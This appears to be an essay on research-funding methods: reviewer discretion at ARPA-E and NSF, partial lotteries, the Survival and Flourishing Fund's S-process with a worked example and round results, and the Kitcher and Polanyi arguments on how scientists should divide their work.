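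The best evidence on how managers use this freedom comes from ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2020), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney compared its reviewers' scores with its funding decisions. They found that programme directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer rated the proposal highly. In our example, they would have tended to favour the proposal scored 5, 5, 1, 1. This is much better evidence of how directors choose than of whether the projects they rescued were worth the money.

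NSF has also tried funding research without outside reviewers. From 1990 to 2006, its officers could award small exploratory grants on their own judgement. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander evaluated these in 2013, using citations, interviews and a survey, and judged the scheme highly successful at producing transformative results. They also found that officers had spent far less on it than the rules allowed. I would put more weight on the second finding, because grantees judge their own grants generously. People with the power to back a hunch often don't use it. According to Grant, in *NSF Sans Peer Review*, a later NSF scheme offered interdisciplinary projects up to $1 million over five years. It worked like a champion rule with two champions, since researchers couldn't apply until at least two programme managers had approved in writing.

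### Drawing lots

Funders who can't tell the best proposals apart can also use a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the proposals that aren't good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Some funders support the clear favourites directly and draw lots only for the proposals near the cut-off.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which are for unconventional ideas. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have run trials of lotteries, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate proposals. A survey of applicants in New Zealand, published in 2020, found that 63% accepted a lottery for the Explorer Grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grant.

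A proposal that is hard to justify does better in a lottery than under averaging, because once it passes the threshold it has the same chance as a well-argued one. But a lottery also ignores strong support, such as the 5s that two advisers gave latent knowledge, even if they had good reasons for those scores. A judge who picks the better proposal in only 60% of pairs still does better than chance, so lotteries make most sense among proposals whose scores differ by less than the noise in review. Conference experiments suggest that this noise is large.

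Supporters of lotteries also hope to save researchers' time. The Institute for Progress' *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants* reports that an NSF proposal takes an average of 116 hours to write. If one proposal in five succeeds, applicants together spend 580 hours writing proposals for each grant awarded. The same document equates the 116 hours with nearly 45% of researchers' time, which can't be right for one proposal, since 116 hours is about 6% of a 2,000-hour working year. A lottery saves time only if the threshold for entry is low enough that applicants stop polishing their proposals.

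I think funders underrate another benefit of lotteries. Funders usually can't learn whether their grants made a difference, because they give the money to the applicants they like best, who might have done better anyway. If 60 proposals pass the threshold and the funder draws 20, the other 40 are a fair comparison group. The reviewers could also keep their scores and check five years later whether the winners they rated highest did better than those they rated lowest.

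### How the S-process allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to organisations that work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's future. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF uses a method called the S-process (the S stands for simulation) to combine judgements. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and Tallinn.

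Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, explains the steps from the point of view of a recommender, as SFF calls its evaluators:

1. Organisations apply. A separate group of people can send them small, quick "speculation grants", and an application normally needs at least $10,000 of these to reach the main round.
2. Recommenders read the applications and investigate some of them. For each one, they draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the organisation already has.
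3. They discuss the applications in three or four meetings of about three hours each, and adjust their curves.
4. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender will control.
5. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn. At each turn, it gives $1,000 of that recommender's money to whichever applicant her curves rate highest at that point, counting what everyone has already given.
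6. The turns continue until the money runs out. The funders have the final say.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are the recommenders, each controls $300,000, and the algorithm moves $100,000 at a time. Three labs have applied for funding, one each for work on monitoring, forecasting and latent knowledge. The table shows how much good Ruth and Daniel think each $100,000 would do.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
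|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on monitoring | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ruth on forecasting | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Ruth on latent knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Daniel on monitoring | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Daniel on forecasting | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Daniel on latent knowledge | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Ruth's first $100,000 goes to monitoring, a payment she rates 10, and Daniel's goes to latent knowledge, a payment he rates 9. Their second payments go to the same directions, and each of them rates theirs 8. On her last turn, Ruth rates a third payment to monitoring at 6 and a first payment to forecasting at 7, so her money goes to forecasting. Daniel's last payment, which he rates 7, goes to latent knowledge. Latent knowledge ends up with $300,000, monitoring with $200,000 and forecasting with $100,000.

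If the funder had averaged the curves and spent the same $600,000 on the six highest values, monitoring would have got $300,000, forecasting $200,000 and latent knowledge $100,000. Averaging Ruth's zeros with Daniel's values for latent knowledge halves his values, whereas in the S-process her zeros only stop her own money from going there.

Ruth also gains nothing by exaggerating. If she doubled all her numbers, each of her turns would have the same result, whereas in a plain average she would double her influence. Larks, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the process gives evaluators less incentive to be dishonest than other systems do. Some incentive remains, because if Ruth and Daniel both love the same lab, either of them can pretend to like it less and let the other fund it.

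### What happened in SFF's rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the system generally favours whatever at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Twelve people took part in that round, six on a main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. SFF also created an artificial recommender whose curves were an average of everyone's, so we can compare funding driven by one recommender's enthusiasm with funding based on the average.

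| Recommended by | MIRI | FAR AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Freedom track | $1,561,000 | $10,000 |
| Fairness track | $0 | $170,000 |
| Artificial average | $0 | $676,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $919,000 |

MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, got 97% of its recommendation from one track. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, got 74% of its recommendation from the average. MIRI looks like the direction at the start of this section with a few passionate supporters, and FAR AI looks like the broadly acceptable one.

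The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks in the table. The average takes account of money that others have given, so MIRI may have been passed over because the freedom track had already given it plenty. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI and so had a conflict of interest. Most of both totals ($1,392,000 for MIRI and $719,000 for FAR AI) consisted of promises to match other people's donations.

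Recommenders could publicly object to a grant but not block it. At least two of them disowned the recommendation to fund a company called Ovelle Bio, but the recommended amount was still $667,000.

The funder's trust in each recommender matters at least as much as the curves. SFF had expected to spend $2 million to $4 million through each of the smaller tracks, but the three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the three fairness recommenders $1.8 million. On average, each freedom recommender directed about $4.7 million, each of the six main-track recommenders about $2.5 million, and each fairness recommender about $0.6 million. An organisation whose only champion was on the fairness track therefore had much less money to draw on.

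Because recommenders supply whole curves, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also calculate how it would distribute money beyond its actual budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates distributing another $15 million. MIRI received nearly three times as much as the evaluation organisation METR in the actual round, but it would get only $160,000 of the new money, while METR would get $1,210,000. A new donor couldn't have learned this from a ranking of the organisations.

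The S-process lets a recommender act on her hunches, but she still has to form them. Mowshowitz had more than a hundred applications to judge and about $1 million to allocate, and he compares the work to blitz chess. He read most applications once. He gave extra weight to organisations that other funders would find hard to understand, and less to famous ones like METR, which could raise money elsewhere. But he was most confident when he could verify some excellent work, or when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it. He says this favours insiders, so Daniel may not need to justify latent knowledge to a whole panel, but he may still need to know someone on it.

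*SFF is very suboptimal*, a harsher account by a recommender from the 2026 round, says that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours, that applicants wait five months for a decision, and that several recommenders' curves didn't match their opinions. One experienced recommender had drawn curves implying that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, and changed them when the writer objected. A commenter who thought they might be that recommender said the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism as a whole. SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that it had approved over $8 million in quick grants that April and May.

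The problem with the curves seems the most serious of these, because it affects the elicitation itself. Ruth may know that a lab is excellent but have no idea how much its eleventh $100,000 would achieve. The algorithm will use whatever number she submits, even if it is a default she never looked at.

The writer still guesses that SFF's grants produce over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget, and likes the basic idea of having several recommenders compete for the funder's trust. Habryka has since started a rival version. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz expects its first round to be about $20 million. SFF has grown from $2.01 million in a 2019 round to almost $35 million in 2025, so donors evidently like the method. Nobody seems to have compared the results of SFF's grants with the results of grants made in other ways.

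### Why the best direction shouldn't get everyone

Falling curves matter even if all the advisers agree. The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Even if each researcher is right to think the same direction is the most promising, perhaps they should not all work on it.

Suppose ten researchers can each work on one of two directions. If n people work on the stronger one, its chance of success is 0.7(1 − 0.7ⁿ). For the weaker one, it is 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ). Each extra person helps less than the one before, and the chances stay below 70% and 40% however many people are added.

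If all ten join the stronger direction, the chance of success is 68%. If seven work on the stronger and three on the weaker, the chances are 64.2% and 26.3%. As long as the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.642) × (1 − 0.263) = 0.736

or about 74%. No other split does better. The last three people on the stronger direction were adding only about four percentage points between them, so the community loses little by moving them.

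The weaker direction is still weaker at every team size, and all ten researchers could agree on that. A ranking or a promise score would put it second, and a funder who funded only the top-ranked direction would give it nothing. To guide funding, experts would have to say how valuable a direction is with three people working on it and with ten, which surveys rarely ask.

The gain from splitting depends on whether the two directions succeed or fail independently. If the weaker direction could succeed only where the stronger one also succeeds, the seven–three split would give 64%, and the funder would do better to put all ten into the stronger one. Before splitting the money, the funder should ask whether the same discovery would make both directions fail. Monitoring and latent knowledge look fairly independent, since a monitor can catch sabotage by watching what an agent does, even if nobody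 can find out what it knows.

Kitcher also asked how a community could reach the right split without anyone directing it. If every researcher joins the direction that is most likely to succeed, all ten choose the stronger one. Suppose instead that they care about credit, and that the people on a successful direction share it equally. With all ten on the stronger direction, each expects 0.68 ÷ 10, or 0.068 of a prize. One who moved to the weaker direction alone would expect 0.12, so somebody moves. People stop moving when seven are on the stronger direction and three on the weaker, which is also the best division of labour. At that point, a member of the larger group expects 0.092 and would drop to 0.076 by switching, and a member of the smaller group expects 0.088 and would drop to 0.082.

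(The match is exact because of the numbers chosen. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that such models let every scientist know the chances of success and what everybody else is working on. Without that knowledge, a community can settle on a much worse split.)

### Leaving the choice to scientists

In "The Republic of Science" (1962), Michael Polanyi argued for leaving such decisions to individual scientists. He imagines a group putting together a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each person works alone on a separate copy, the group goes no faster than one person would. If a leader plans everyone's moves in advance, the group can use only what the leader can foresee. They do best by working on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever someone else fits a piece.

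Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way. They read each other's results and choose the next problem to suit their own skills. This lets them act on tacit knowledge without explaining it to a central office. Nobody can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping areas together cover all of science. Polanyi accepted that somebody has to hand out public money. He wanted scientific opinion to guide that money towards the most promising people and subjects, and to keep shifting it between fields until no further shift would bring a gain.

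He also doubted that anyone could steer science towards useful results. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC programme when someone asked what practical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bombs were dropped that August.

The usual objection is that some problems are too urgent to wait for scientists to adjust to each other. The Covid-19 pandemic is a good test, because thousands of researchers responded at once, mostly on their own initiative. In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the resulting treatment trials and found that only about 5% of the trial arms were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. Britain ran one large trial across its hospitals, RECOVERY, which showed within about three months that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths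 among patients on ventilators by around a third.

Polanyi could reply that doctors already knew what question to ask about dexamethasone, and that planning works much better for testing a treatment than for discovering one. That seems right, and it suggests coordinating research on monitoring more tightly than research on latent knowledge. Ruth's field could already agree on a shared set of scripted sabotage tests, but anyone planning research on latent knowledge would mostly be choosing which guess everyone must make.

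But individual choice can also fail a field that is still looking for ideas, if the work needs a team. Suppose the weaker direction has no chance with fewer than five people and a 40% chance with five or more. A five–five split would then give about a 75% chance that at least one direction succeeds, against 68% with everybody on the stronger one. No researcher will leave the stronger direction, because one person working alone on the weaker one achieves nothing and gets no credit. The funder can fix this without telling anyone what to work on, by offering to pay for the weaker direction as soon as five people have signed up.
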